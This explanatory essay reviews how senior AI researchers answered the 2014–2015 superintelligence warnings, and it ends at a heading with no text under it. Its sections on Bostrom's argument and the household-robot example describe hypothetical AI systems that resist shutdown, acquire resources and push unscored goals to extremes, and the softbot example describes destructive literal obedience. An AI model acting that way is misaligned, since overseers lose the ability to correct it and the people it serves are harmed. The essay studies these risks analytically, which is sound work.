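# How senior AI researchers answered the 2014–2015 warnings about superintelligence

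## What were the warnings, and who answered them?

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day escape human control and destroy humanity. Several senior AI researchers answered them in public over the following year. The best-known answers came from Rodney Brooks, Oren Etzioni, Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who had all worked in the field for decades. None of the four believed machines were about to seize power, but they differed widely in how much of the warning they accepted.

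The fear of superintelligence was already old in 2014. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, quote the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who thought that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. Brundage (2015) notes in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, that until 2014 most serious writing on the subject appeared in conference papers and edited volumes. Then, within about eight months, the subject reached newspapers, a best-seller list and the BBC.

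### The warnings of 2014

The year's first warning took its cue from *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a scientist whose mind ends up in a computer. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, published on 1 May in the London newspaper *The Independent*, that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. Hawking's co-authors were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A version of the text was already circulating in April, when Wei quoted it in *We should take Skynet seriously*.

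Hawking and his three co-authors ordered the dangers by how soon they might arrive. Armed forces were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring both great wealth and great economic dislocation. Further ahead, machines might redesign themselves repeatedly until they could outwit any human leader or investor. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was working on the long-term danger. One of these was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Moss (2014), announcing the article on a Cambridge University page, mentioned that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the centre's advisory board. They were therefore partly asking for more of the work their own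 institute did, though that is no argument against them.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* went on sale in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September (Chen, 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). Although it is a dense work of philosophy, it became a *Times* best-seller, which The New Yorker noted with some surprise in *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and compared AI with nuclear weapons.

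He went further on 24 October, at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said, as quoted in Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. Musk added that in such stories the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure he can control the demon, and it never works out. He also called for international regulation. The demon remark was a small part of a long conversation about rockets. *AeroAstro turns 100*, from MIT News, covered Musk's plans for Mars and for landing a booster on a floating platform, but didn't mention the remark.

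Hawking's second warning came about in a similar way. On 2 December 2014, the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported an interview about his new speech system, which learned his habits and suggested his next word. Asked about this modest AI, Hawking replied that full artificial intelligence could "spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that people could not compete because biological evolution is slow.

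Two of these four warnings were written arguments. The other two were remarks of a few sentences, and these spread more widely. In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, regretted that most readers had probably learned that Hawking found AI scary but not why. It therefore matters whether a researcher answering "the warnings" was answering a brief remark about a demon or a 350-page book.

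### What Bostrom argued

Bostrom's case rests on a few terms. *Narrow AI* does one kind of task. A chess engine, for example, can beat every human player but can do nothing else. Bostrom (2014) judged in *Superintelligence* that essentially all the systems then in use were narrow. *Human-level AI*, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would do most intellectual work about as well as people do. An example would be a single program that could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and train its new staff.

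The standard definition of *superintelligence* comes from Bostrom's late-1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. A machine that made better discoveries than the best physicists and negotiated better than the best diplomats would meet part of this definition. An *intelligence explosion* is the process that might produce a superintelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, he argued, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. For example, a program might rewrite its own planning code, and the improved version might then find further changes that the original had missed.

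With these in hand, the argument takes four steps.

1. A machine could surpass people. Nothing marks the human brain as a ceiling, and digital minds have advantages that brains lack: Brundage lists the ease of copying them, editing them and adding memory or processing power. Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a ratio, the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. Write *I* for the system's intelligence, *O* for effort and *R* for difficulty, and the rate of change is d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. While human engineers supply the effort, *O* stays fairly flat. Once the system supplies most of it, *O* grows along with *I*, and if *R* holds steady the growth becomes exponential. If *R* rises in proportion to *I* as well, the two cancel and progress is only steady.

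2. Its goals need not be ours. Bostrom held that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, because intelligence is a matter of how well an agent reaches its goals and not of which goals it has. He called this the orthogonality thesis. A being as clever as Einstein could, without contradiction, want only to count blades of grass.

3. Most goals give a capable machine reasons to gain resources and to avoid being stopped. In an interview of September 2014, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he used the example of a superintelligent agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. It has no malice. But people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it has a motive to get rid of them, and their bodies contain atoms that it could use. An aim that helps with nearly any task in this way is an *instrumental goal*. Bostrom's list of them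 also includes self-improvement and keeping one's present goals unchanged.

4. So the work of controlling such a machine must start early. Somebody has to find a final goal that would be good for humanity and a reliable way to build it in, and Bostrom said that nobody yet knew how. Several approaches that looked plausible had already failed on inspection. Pulling the plug was no answer to him either, since an agent much cleverer than its makers would foresee the attempt.

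Nowhere in this does Bostrom say that superintelligence is near. He wrote in his preface that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough and that no one could date one with any precision. When the interviewer asked how long humanity had, he replied "Nobody knows." Surveys of AI experts, which put even odds on human-level AI by about mid-century, struck him as giving too little weight to late dates: Bostrom thought that the chance of its not arriving by 2075, or even by 2100, was higher than the 10 per cent the experts allowed. He was cautious about narrow systems too. He guessed that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016. (The younger Bostrom had been bolder. The 1990s paper with the definition set out a case for superhuman AI by about 2033.)

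Bostrom did expect the last stretch, from human-level AI to superintelligence, to go quickly. He compared human-level AI to a railway station that the train might pass without slowing down. If he was right, people could not count on having time to solve the control problem after human-level machines arrived, so the machines being many years away was no reason to wait. MIRI argued that it would be little comfort to learn that AGI was 200 years away if safe AGI was 250 years away. Many critics missed this point. The philosopher John Searle, who had read the book, summarised it as a warning that "we will soon have intelligent computers", and Brundage complained of numerous opinion pieces that tried to refute Bostrom by listing what current AI could not do.

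The argument still had gaps, mostly in its first step. Brundage found the book persuasive overall, but he did not think Bostrom had settled whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. He cited the economist Robin Hanson, who sees intelligence as a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it.

### The four who answered

Of the four, Rodney Brooks was the best known outside the field. He had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. By 2014 he was an emeritus professor and ran the technical side of Rethink Robotics, which he had founded to build factory robots. His academic reputation came from robots that work by simple, fast links between sensing and moving, with little central reasoning. He published his essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*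 on Rethink's blog in November 2014.

Oren Etzioni replied to Hawking and Musk in an online essay in December 2014. He had just become the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Seattle research institute funded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. He was also a professor at the University of Washington, where he worked on extracting knowledge from the web. His programs scanned millions of pages for phrases like "cities such as Paris", from which they recorded that Paris is a city.

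In 2014, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University became president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He had worked on machine learning since long before it became popular, and was known especially for methods that train many small models and combine their predictions by voting.

Eric Horvitz headed Microsoft Research's main laboratory in Redmond and had himself been AAAI president a few years before. He built programs that make decisions under uncertainty. Such a program multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. In January 2015, the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* reported that he thought machines might achieve consciousness, but that he said of losing control of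 them: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." That month he, Dietterich, Hawking and Musk signed an open letter calling for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. In October, Horvitz and Dietterich published a joint essay on the risks in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American society for computing.

All four men had built their careers outside deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on very large sets of examples. The technique was on the rise in 2014. Noema's interview with Bostrom that year, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, mentions that Google had just bought the AI company DeepMind and that deep learning had spread quickly to Microsoft, Baidu and Twitter. Nearly all the leading systems of 2026 descend from deep learning. The four judged the future of AI from long experience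 of methods that it was about to overtake. They had probably learned from that experience how often the field's promises fail, but because of it they probably also had less feel for a technique that kept improving as people fed it more data and computing power.

The label should not be given too much importance. Horvitz's laboratory had helped to bring deep networks into speech recognition. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, was also doubtful in early 2015. Brundage quotes him suggesting that AI research might one day hit "a kind of wall".

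Russell makes it harder to sort the two sides by expertise. He had co-written the textbook from which most students learned AI, he was as senior as any of the four, and he too worked outside deep learning. His field, rational decision-making, was close to Horvitz's, and he based his worry on the same mathematics. In a reply to Brooks and others, which MIRI quotes, Russell set consciousness aside and defined the danger as "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of a badly specified goal. If a system can adjust *n* quantities but its goal covers only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values because the goal doesn't constrain them. For example, if a factory controller is told only to maximise output and minimise cost, nothing in its goal stops it from polluting the river next door.

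AI researchers were therefore divided among themselves. The disagreement surfaced on 14 November 2014, when the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a long talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier dismissed the fear of AI as a kind of religion. Brooks and Russell both responded, on opposite sides. The psychologist Steven Pinker also responded, asking why clever machines would want to depose their masters. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), MIRI answered that they would not need to want this, because a machine whose only goal was to calculate more digits of pi would still have a use for every computer on Earth.

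| Date | Who | Warning or answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2014 | Hawking and colleagues | Warning: creating AI could be the last event in human history |
| July 2014 | Bostrom | Warning: *Superintelligence* appears in Britain |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk | Warning: "summoning the demon" |
| November 2014 | Brooks | Answer: AI is a tool, not a threat |
| 14 November 2014 | Lanier | Answer: the fear of AI is a myth |
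| 2 December 2014 | Hawking | Warning: full AI could end the human race |
| December 2014 | Etzioni | Answer: online essay replying to Hawking and Musk |
| January 2015 | Horvitz | Answer: people will not lose control |
| October 2015 | Dietterich and Horvitz | Answer: joint essay on the risks of AI |

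## What had these researchers said about AI danger before the warnings?

Three of the four had addressed the dangers of AI before Bostrom's book came out. Etzioni co-wrote a technical paper on the subject in 1994. Horvitz set up an expert panel on it in 2008, with Etzioni and Dietterich among the members, and Dietterich discussed it at length with a charity evaluator in April 2014. Brooks was not involved in any of this work. The earlier statements help in judging whether the answers of 2014–2015 changed the subject. If the three already saw AI danger as mostly a matter of faulty software, crime and poorly designed controls, they did not adopt that view to deflect Hawking's or Bostrom's warnings.

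### The softbot that deletes the wrong files

In the early 1990s Etzioni was building *softbots*, programs that carry out a user's orders by issuing commands on a computer. He and Daniel Weld, a colleague at the University of Washington, asked how such a program could obey an order without doing damage. Weld and Etzioni (1994) titled their paper *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, after the law in Isaac Asimov's science fiction that forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm.

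In the main example of "The First Law of Robotics", a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, a user tells a softbot, or software agent, to bring disk usage below 90 per cent. It does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that had no backup. In another example, a robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Two decades later, Dietterich and Horvitz called this kind of accident, in which a machine causes harm while following its instructions, the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem.

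To avoid such accidents, a program needs a definition of harm that it can compute with. Weld and Etzioni considered several existing ways to provide one. Programmers could score every possible state of the world, so that lost files count against the agent. But then the agent has to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case it must examine every plan. Programmers could also require a logical proof that each action is harmless, which takes far too long. Or they could build agents with carefully engineered reactions to their surroundings and no planning, much like Brooks's robots. Weld and Etzioni objected that programmers would have to redo the engineering for every new goal and for every user with a different idea of harm.

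They settled for a less expressive but faster method, in which they attached a short list of conditions to the agent's *planner*, the part of the program that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal.

A *dont-disturb* constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if every instance of *C* that holds before the agent acts still holds after each of its actions. For example, if *C* requires all of a user's files to be private and one is already public, the agent need not hide that file, but it must not expose any others. Because the constraints forbid only new violations, an agent that does nothing satisfies them all, so they can never contradict one another.

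A *restore* constraint is milder. A softbot may break the condition temporarily, as long as the condition holds again in the final state *W*ₙ. For instance, a softbot that searches old mail may unpack compressed files if it compresses them again afterwards. If the user's goal conflicts with a *restore* constraint, the goal takes priority, but it doesn't take priority over safety.

The disk example shows how a planner uses all this. The user requires that every file either be on a backup tape or still exist. To free some space, the planner considers deleting paper.tex. It works out that this would break the constraint if paper.tex is not on tape. It then has four possible repairs.

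1. *Disavow.* If the supposed damage was already there at the start, the action is harmless and may stay in the plan. That fails here, because paper.tex still exists.
2. *Confront.* Some actions do damage only under certain conditions, and the planner can make sure that those conditions don't arise. The delete command always deletes, so this fails too.
3. *Evade.* The planner can add a step that keeps the constraint true after the action. Here it can copy paper.tex to tape first.
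4. *Refuse.* Otherwise the planner drops the action and looks for another way to free space. If the only way is to destroy valuable files, the agent does not carry out the order.

The check itself takes little computing time, which grows with the number of effects an action has multiplied by the length of the constraint. But Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and that every action has a predictable result. None of these assumptions holds on a highway, and they hardly hold on a shared computer. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged this and called weakening the assumptions the most important open question.

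They also left open how much waste an agent should be allowed. To make an omelette you have to break some eggs, they wrote, but how many? An agent that must waste as little as possible may have to compare every plan, which was the problem they had set out to avoid. On the second half of Asimov's law, which covers harm through inaction, they got little further than the familiar message asking whether you really want to delete all your files. They guessed that users would find a more watchful agent extremely annoying.

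The method also protects only what somebody has thought to list, so Russell's point about badly specified goals applies to constraints as well. Even so, Weld and Etzioni had seen in 1994 that a machine can do harm by doing exactly what it was told, and Bostrom's paperclip maker example depends on the same insight. They did not imagine an agent cleverer than its user. They printed all three of Asimov's laws, including the third, under which a robot protects its own existence, but they formalised only parts of the first.

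Weld and Etzioni warned in 1994 that "society will reject autonomous agents" without credible means of making them safe. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) quoted this warning two decades later as a reason to work on robust systems.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

By the late 2000s the popular worry was the *Singularity*, the idea that smarter-than-human machines would bring change too fast for people to follow. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had popularised it as a possible end of the human era, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as a coming utopia. Horvitz, then president of AAAI, was unimpressed by both. "Technologists are replacing religion," he said in the New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), comparing their ideas to the Rapture. But he thought AI researchers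 would eventually have to make some sort of statement because people with such views had become so vocal.

So he convened the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, with Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chair. AAAI lists 25 members and says their task included responding to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The panel met on 21–22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs liked the echo of 1975, when biologists had met there to discuss the risks of genetic engineering, but they thought the similarity was only symbolic. The biologists were reacting to a sudden advance and had halted some experiments, whereas AI researchers were openly a little disappointed by the pace of their own field.

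Horvitz and Selman published *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report, in August 2009. The first of the panel's three groups had examined the fear of losing control. It was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". It wanted scientists to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Five years before *Superintelligence*, it explicitly reframed the issue by calling for a "re-focusing of attention on actionable, shorter-term challenges".

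The group's members still agreed on the value of research into understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, and some wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that others could study how likely it was. Horvitz and Selman recommended that scientists share the reasons for their "overall comfort", but they did not set those reasons out. The closest they came to an argument was the remark about slow progress.

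The panel's second group seems to have shifted toward the near term during the study. AAAI had planned it as a group on the "nature and timing" of disruptive advances, and *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), IJCAI's programme note for a public briefing that July, still described it that way. In the August report, it was the group on shorter-term challenges. The change may only have been a tidier title, but the report has nothing on timing under that heading.

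Most of the report's practical content came from this group. Its members worried that criminals or hostile governments would build malware that could study its victims over long periods and then secretly act against them. They knew of no such case but wanted defensive research before one appeared. They also asked for smoother transitions between automatic and human control, and for machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainty. The third group took up law and ethics, including who should pay when an autonomous system does something costly and unforeseen, and what happens when machines display feelings they do not have. According to The New York Times, the researchers also discussed job losses and agreed that robots able to kill on their own were already here or would be soon.

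The panel was less united than its report suggests. The group on control reported scepticism about an intelligence explosion, but its chair, David McAllester, expected one. He discussed the Singularity that summer with the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, who reported in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009), that McAllester thought it would definitely happen eventually and could happen within a couple of decades. McAllester expected two milestones. First, people would converse easily with computers, and would notice this when automated help systems became useful. An "AI chain reaction", his name for an intelligence explosion, would follow. We have now passed the first milestone.

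Outside critics disliked the reassurance. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) expected machines much more intelligent than people within the lifetimes of children already born. His complaint differed from Bostrom's because he allowed that people might well stay in control of the machines, and feared what those people would do with them. The engineer Itamar Arel came closer to the later warnings in a comment published with the 2012 reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. He attributed the panel's outlook to disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, said that one might come soon, and described deep learning as a promising line of research. He wrote that dismissing the scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". The panel's final report had still not appeared by 2012.

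In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that its members had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. Since then, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear, thanks in large part to deep learning. Selman noted that nobody had predicted this advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This counts against the panel's scepticism, at least about timing, because its members expected their field's slow progress to continue, but it sped up soon afterwards.

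### What Dietterich told GiveWell

In early 2014 GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, was trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had hardly engaged with arguments about dangerous AI. Its staff asked three senior researchers, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and spoke to two of them in February. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014) reports that Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had sat on the panel, thought advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years and ranked computer viruses and privacy above it. Russell, by contrast, said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) that the case for putting the subject off had weakened, and that colleagues avoided it partly because they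 took talk of risk as an attack on their field. He also thought they lacked a technical framework for studying it.

Dietterich spoke with GiveWell on 28 April 2014, three days before Hawking's article in *The Independent* and more than two months before Bostrom's book. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) is a summary rather than a transcript, but it gives a fairly full picture of his views.

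Dietterich's first concern was crime. He thought that malware able to mutate over time was already feasible, and that its makers would hardly care how far the damage spread. Such programs might imitate customers on banking websites, and bots might spread false news through social networks to cause a panic and move share prices. He suspected that automated insider trading was already happening, and he knew of no group of AI researchers working on law enforcement.

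Dietterich was interested in machines that share decisions with people as a partial remedy. A *mixed autonomy* system acts alone in easy cases and consults a human operator in hard ones. The armed forces wanted this so that one pilot could control several drones, since each drone needed several pilots and support staff at the time. The main difficulty is getting the machine to recognise which decisions are hard. Dietterich was working on this through *competence modelling*, which means giving a system a model of what it can and cannot do so that, for example, an aircraft avoids conditions too complex for it to handle.

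He doubted that runaway self-improvement would happen but did not rule it out. He argued that learning programs fill up their storage and stop, and that few people had studied how a machine might usefully forget. He had worked on CALO, a digital assistant that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded in the 2000s, and it could run for about a week before its disks were full. This is a weak answer to Good or Bostrom. It explains why the programs of the time stalled, but a machine able to redesign itself could presumably also improve how it forgets.

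Dietterich saw little economic reason to build AGI either, since there is less to gain from automating what people already do well. Russell had told GiveWell two months earlier that the incentives to improve AI were immense, and later events support him, since several of the world's richest companies now openly pursue AGI. Dietterich added that factory robots would do better with a fixed set of goals than with thoughts of their own. That would not have reassured Bostrom, whose example of a dangerous AI, the paperclip maker, also has a fixed goal.

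Dietterich did think AI safety needed more research. He said AI researchers might be no more able to judge the safety of their work than the developers of jet propulsion were to foresee whether it would be used in bombers or record-breaking cars. Etzioni and Weld had shown how hard it would be to build anything like Asimov's laws into AI systems. The field accepted such work as legitimate, but funding agencies preferred to pay for better performance. Dietterich wanted a foundation to bring computer scientists together with lawyers, philosophers and economists, and he suggested AAAI as the organiser. He thought research grants would draw academics to safety questions, and that the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, should eventually support them. His most immediate examples were self-driving cars and medical devices that keep learning after they are sold,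 which nobody knew how to certify as safe.

He had also been on the 2009 panel. He told GiveWell that it was interesting but "did not produce many concrete results".

### Which of the later themes were already there

In their October 2015 essay, Dietterich and Horvitz name five risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, orders that a machine follows too literally, handovers between people and machines, and the effects on jobs and wealth. Researchers had raised all five by April 2014. Weld and Etzioni had written about literal orders twenty years earlier, and the panel had discussed malware, handovers and employment. Dietterich had told GiveWell that faulty code could make a robot dangerous. Researchers had also expressed doubts about an intelligence explosion by then.

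These men had therefore raised near-term reliability before Hawking, Musk and Bostrom gave their warnings. But the panel had met to answer Kurzweil and Vinge, so its turn toward shorter-term problems was also a reply to talk of superintelligence.

Horvitz had meanwhile become more willing to study the fear that people could lose control of AI. Early in 2014 he proposed to Stanford University what became AI100, a study meant to run for a century. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) lists loss of control among 18 suggested topics and asks what research might show this to be impossible or make it less likely. He adds that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", which suggests that he still expected to find them unwarranted.

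Two parts of Bostrom's case were missing from this earlier work. None of the three researchers had discussed instrumental goals, such as staying switched on. Mitchell came closest when he imagined a system that for some reason had a motive to hide what it was doing, but he placed it in the very long run. They also hadn't considered whether working out how to control the machine might take longer than building it.

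## Why did Rodney Brooks call AI a tool and not a threat?

Brooks assumed that a machine could threaten humanity only if it was malevolent, and he thought nobody was close to building one capable of malevolence. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), a November essay reprinted by the robotics news site Robohub, he told readers to relax and called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people who did so had confused real advances in one part of AI with the far larger task of building a "sentient volitional intelligence", a machine that has experiences and wants things. His targets were "high profile people who are in tech but not AI". That description fits Musk, but not Russell, who had signed the first of the year's warnings.

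### What robots knew in 2014

Brooks began with deep learning, the technique behind the excitement. It let machines sort inputs into classes and fit curves to measurements over time, so one program could recognise a cat and another could predict a failure inside a jet engine from a rising temperature. But a network that recognises cats can't tell that they are more like dogs than like salamanders. It can't explain how it recognised a cat or work out what would follow if it were wrong, and it has no goals of its own. Brooks thought a malevolent machine would need all of these things, along with a grasp of what people want and how they behave.

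He then described two of his own products. Rethink sold robots that work beside people, so he had a commercial reason to calm the public, but he also knew exactly how they worked. He suggested that the Roomba had perhaps more will of its own than any other robot, since most others repeated a single motion or were controlled second by second by an operator. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around furniture that someone has moved, and circles over a dirty patch until its sensor no longer picks up the sound of grit. Yet it has no concept of a house, and it treats a person as one more obstacle, whereas even a sheep can tell that people are special. Baxter, Rethink's factory robot, stops reaching for a box if it has dropped the part it was carrying, and it backs off if it bumps into someone. But it has no concept that covers both the person in its way and the person who trains it.

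Brooks said no one was really trying to give such a robot the knowledge of a system like Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The obstacle is the *symbol grounding problem*, the difficulty of tying a word such as "cup" to actual cups. Researchers had spent decades writing common sense down directly. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had collected millions of hand-written logical sentences about the world, and Open Mind Common Sense at MIT had gathered more from volunteers online. Brooks thought researchers were still struggling to make much use of either.

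Rob Bensinger, who answered the essay for MIRI, praised this part of it for dispelling myths about current systems. But he also listed three misreadings of Bostrom that Brooks and others had encouraged. The first was treating worry about AGI as worry about narrow AI. He wrote that nobody was asking whether "a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots could take over the world", and compared the reply to telling people worried about climate change that it is snowing outside. Bensinger was right that the limits of robots in 2014 don't show what later machines will do. Brooks's case therefore also depended on his further argument that the gap would close slowly.

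### Why more computing power would not be enough

Brooks pointed out that winged aircraft had existed for over a century before Russ Tedrake's group at MIT got one to land on a branch, as birds do all the time. Faster computers had helped a little, but most of the advance came from working out the mathematics of stall, the condition in which a wing loses its lift. Brooks argued that a malevolent AI would need several much harder advances: a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He expected this to take thousands of scientists and engineers and, "most likely, centuries".

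He also doubted that brains are computers. Early computer scientists had borrowed ideas from human clerks and from neurons, and people later began to describe the brain as a computer. Brooks said that if somebody simulated a simple worm's brain and reproduced all its behaviour, he might start to believe that simulating a human cortex had some chance of success within 50 years. Three years later he said that biologists had known the full wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons and 7,000 connections, for about 30 years, but members of the project to simulate it reported that they were not yet halfway there.

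Bensinger called the aircraft comparison an "entirely correct point" but said it applied to Kurzweil, who extrapolated from the growth of computing power, and not to Bostrom, who didn't. The second misreading he listed was the assumption that anyone who worries about AGI must be confident that it is near.

Later events support Brooks only in part. The field did need a new idea, and it got one in June 2017, when researchers published the *transformer*, the network design behind today's large language models (LLMs). More data and computing power then took the design much further than he had expected, without researchers first having to simulate a worm.

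### The study of 95 forecasts

Brooks's last argument was that all dates for human-level AI are guesswork. As evidence he cited *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which drew on a database of 257 predictions about AI dating back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 included a timeline for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each timeline to a single date. They then tested two popular jokes about such forecasts. The data didn't support the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, but the most common forecast did match the joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's.

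Brooks concluded, "No one knows, they just guess." He wrote that with spectacular luck, the next 30 years would bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard", and he called worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering".

In a comment that Bensinger quotes, Kaj Sotala, the study's co-author, objected that if nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, it might come late or soon, and "we shouldn't be too confident in our predictions in either direction". Even someone who spread their expectations evenly over the 300 years from 2014 would give human-level AI a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2044, which is large enough to take seriously. Bensinger added that an observer in 1850 could reasonably have doubted that aeroplanes would arrive within 60 years, but had no grounds for saying that they were centuries away.

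Brooks based his estimate of centuries mainly on his list of missing abilities, not on the forecasts, so he didn't quite contradict himself. But he never explained how to get from a list of hard problems to a number of years. His estimate was unusual among his peers. In a 2013 survey that Bensinger reports, the median expert gave a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2070.

One of the study's findings later proved invalid. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data did not sort forecasters into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, where "expert authority" meant roughly an expert's judgement without stated reasons. As a result, they counted several people, including Brooks, as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in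 Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction with embarrassment and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

Stuart Armstrong then recounted the forecasts by profession, and the results appear in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*

| Who made the forecast | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years |
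|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups do look different. The people trying to build AGI were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists choose that line of work. The tendency to say "in about 20 years" still appears in every group but the last. So Brooks could still say that the forecasts were suspiciously alike, but he could no longer say that expertise made no difference to them.

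Russell (2014) challenged Brooks's "centuries" in *Of myths and moonshine*, his reply on Edge. He recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as moonshine, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Russell wrote that the gap between an expert's "impossible" and the breakthrough may be measured "not in centuries, as Rod Brooks suggests, but in hours". He admitted that this proves nothing about AI. The example also makes his case look slightly stronger than it is, since Szilard did not show that uranium would release the necessary neutrons until 1939.

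### Whether a dangerous machine needs malice

The third misreading Bensinger identified was the idea that AI is dangerous only if it is malevolent. In 2012 faulty code in the trading programs of Knight Capital, an American brokerage, made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. The programs did this damage without malice, by efficiently doing something their programmers had not intended. Bensinger also compared an indifferent AI to an invasive species, which can wipe out its rivals without hating them.

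Russell argued that a system with a badly specified goal will often push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme. This is easy to check with an invented example. Suppose a household robot has 10 units of effort to divide between cleaning and care, where care means not breaking the vases. Its designers score it only on cleaning, but the people in the house want both, and value the result at √(cleaning × care).

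| Cleaning | Care | Robot's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | √25 = 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | √16 = 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | √9 = 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | √0 = 0 |

The robot chooses 10 and 0, which is worth nothing to the people it serves. An even split would have given them 5, the most that 10 units can provide. A less capable robot that only reached 8 and 2 would have served them better. Below the top row, every improvement in the robot's score makes them worse off, so in this case the harm comes from the robot being good at raising its score.

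The same robot also has reasons to do what Bostrom feared, even if it has no feelings about people. With 20 units of effort it could score 20, so it gains by acquiring more resources. If somebody switches it off halfway through the job, it scores only 5, so it gains by staying on.

The example assumes that the designers never correct the score. In a real house, someone would notice the first broken vase and instruct the robot to be careful. The disagreement is therefore about whether people would still be able to make such corrections once the machine was much cleverer than they were, and the 2014 essay doesn't discuss this.

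### Brooks's answer to the paperclip maker

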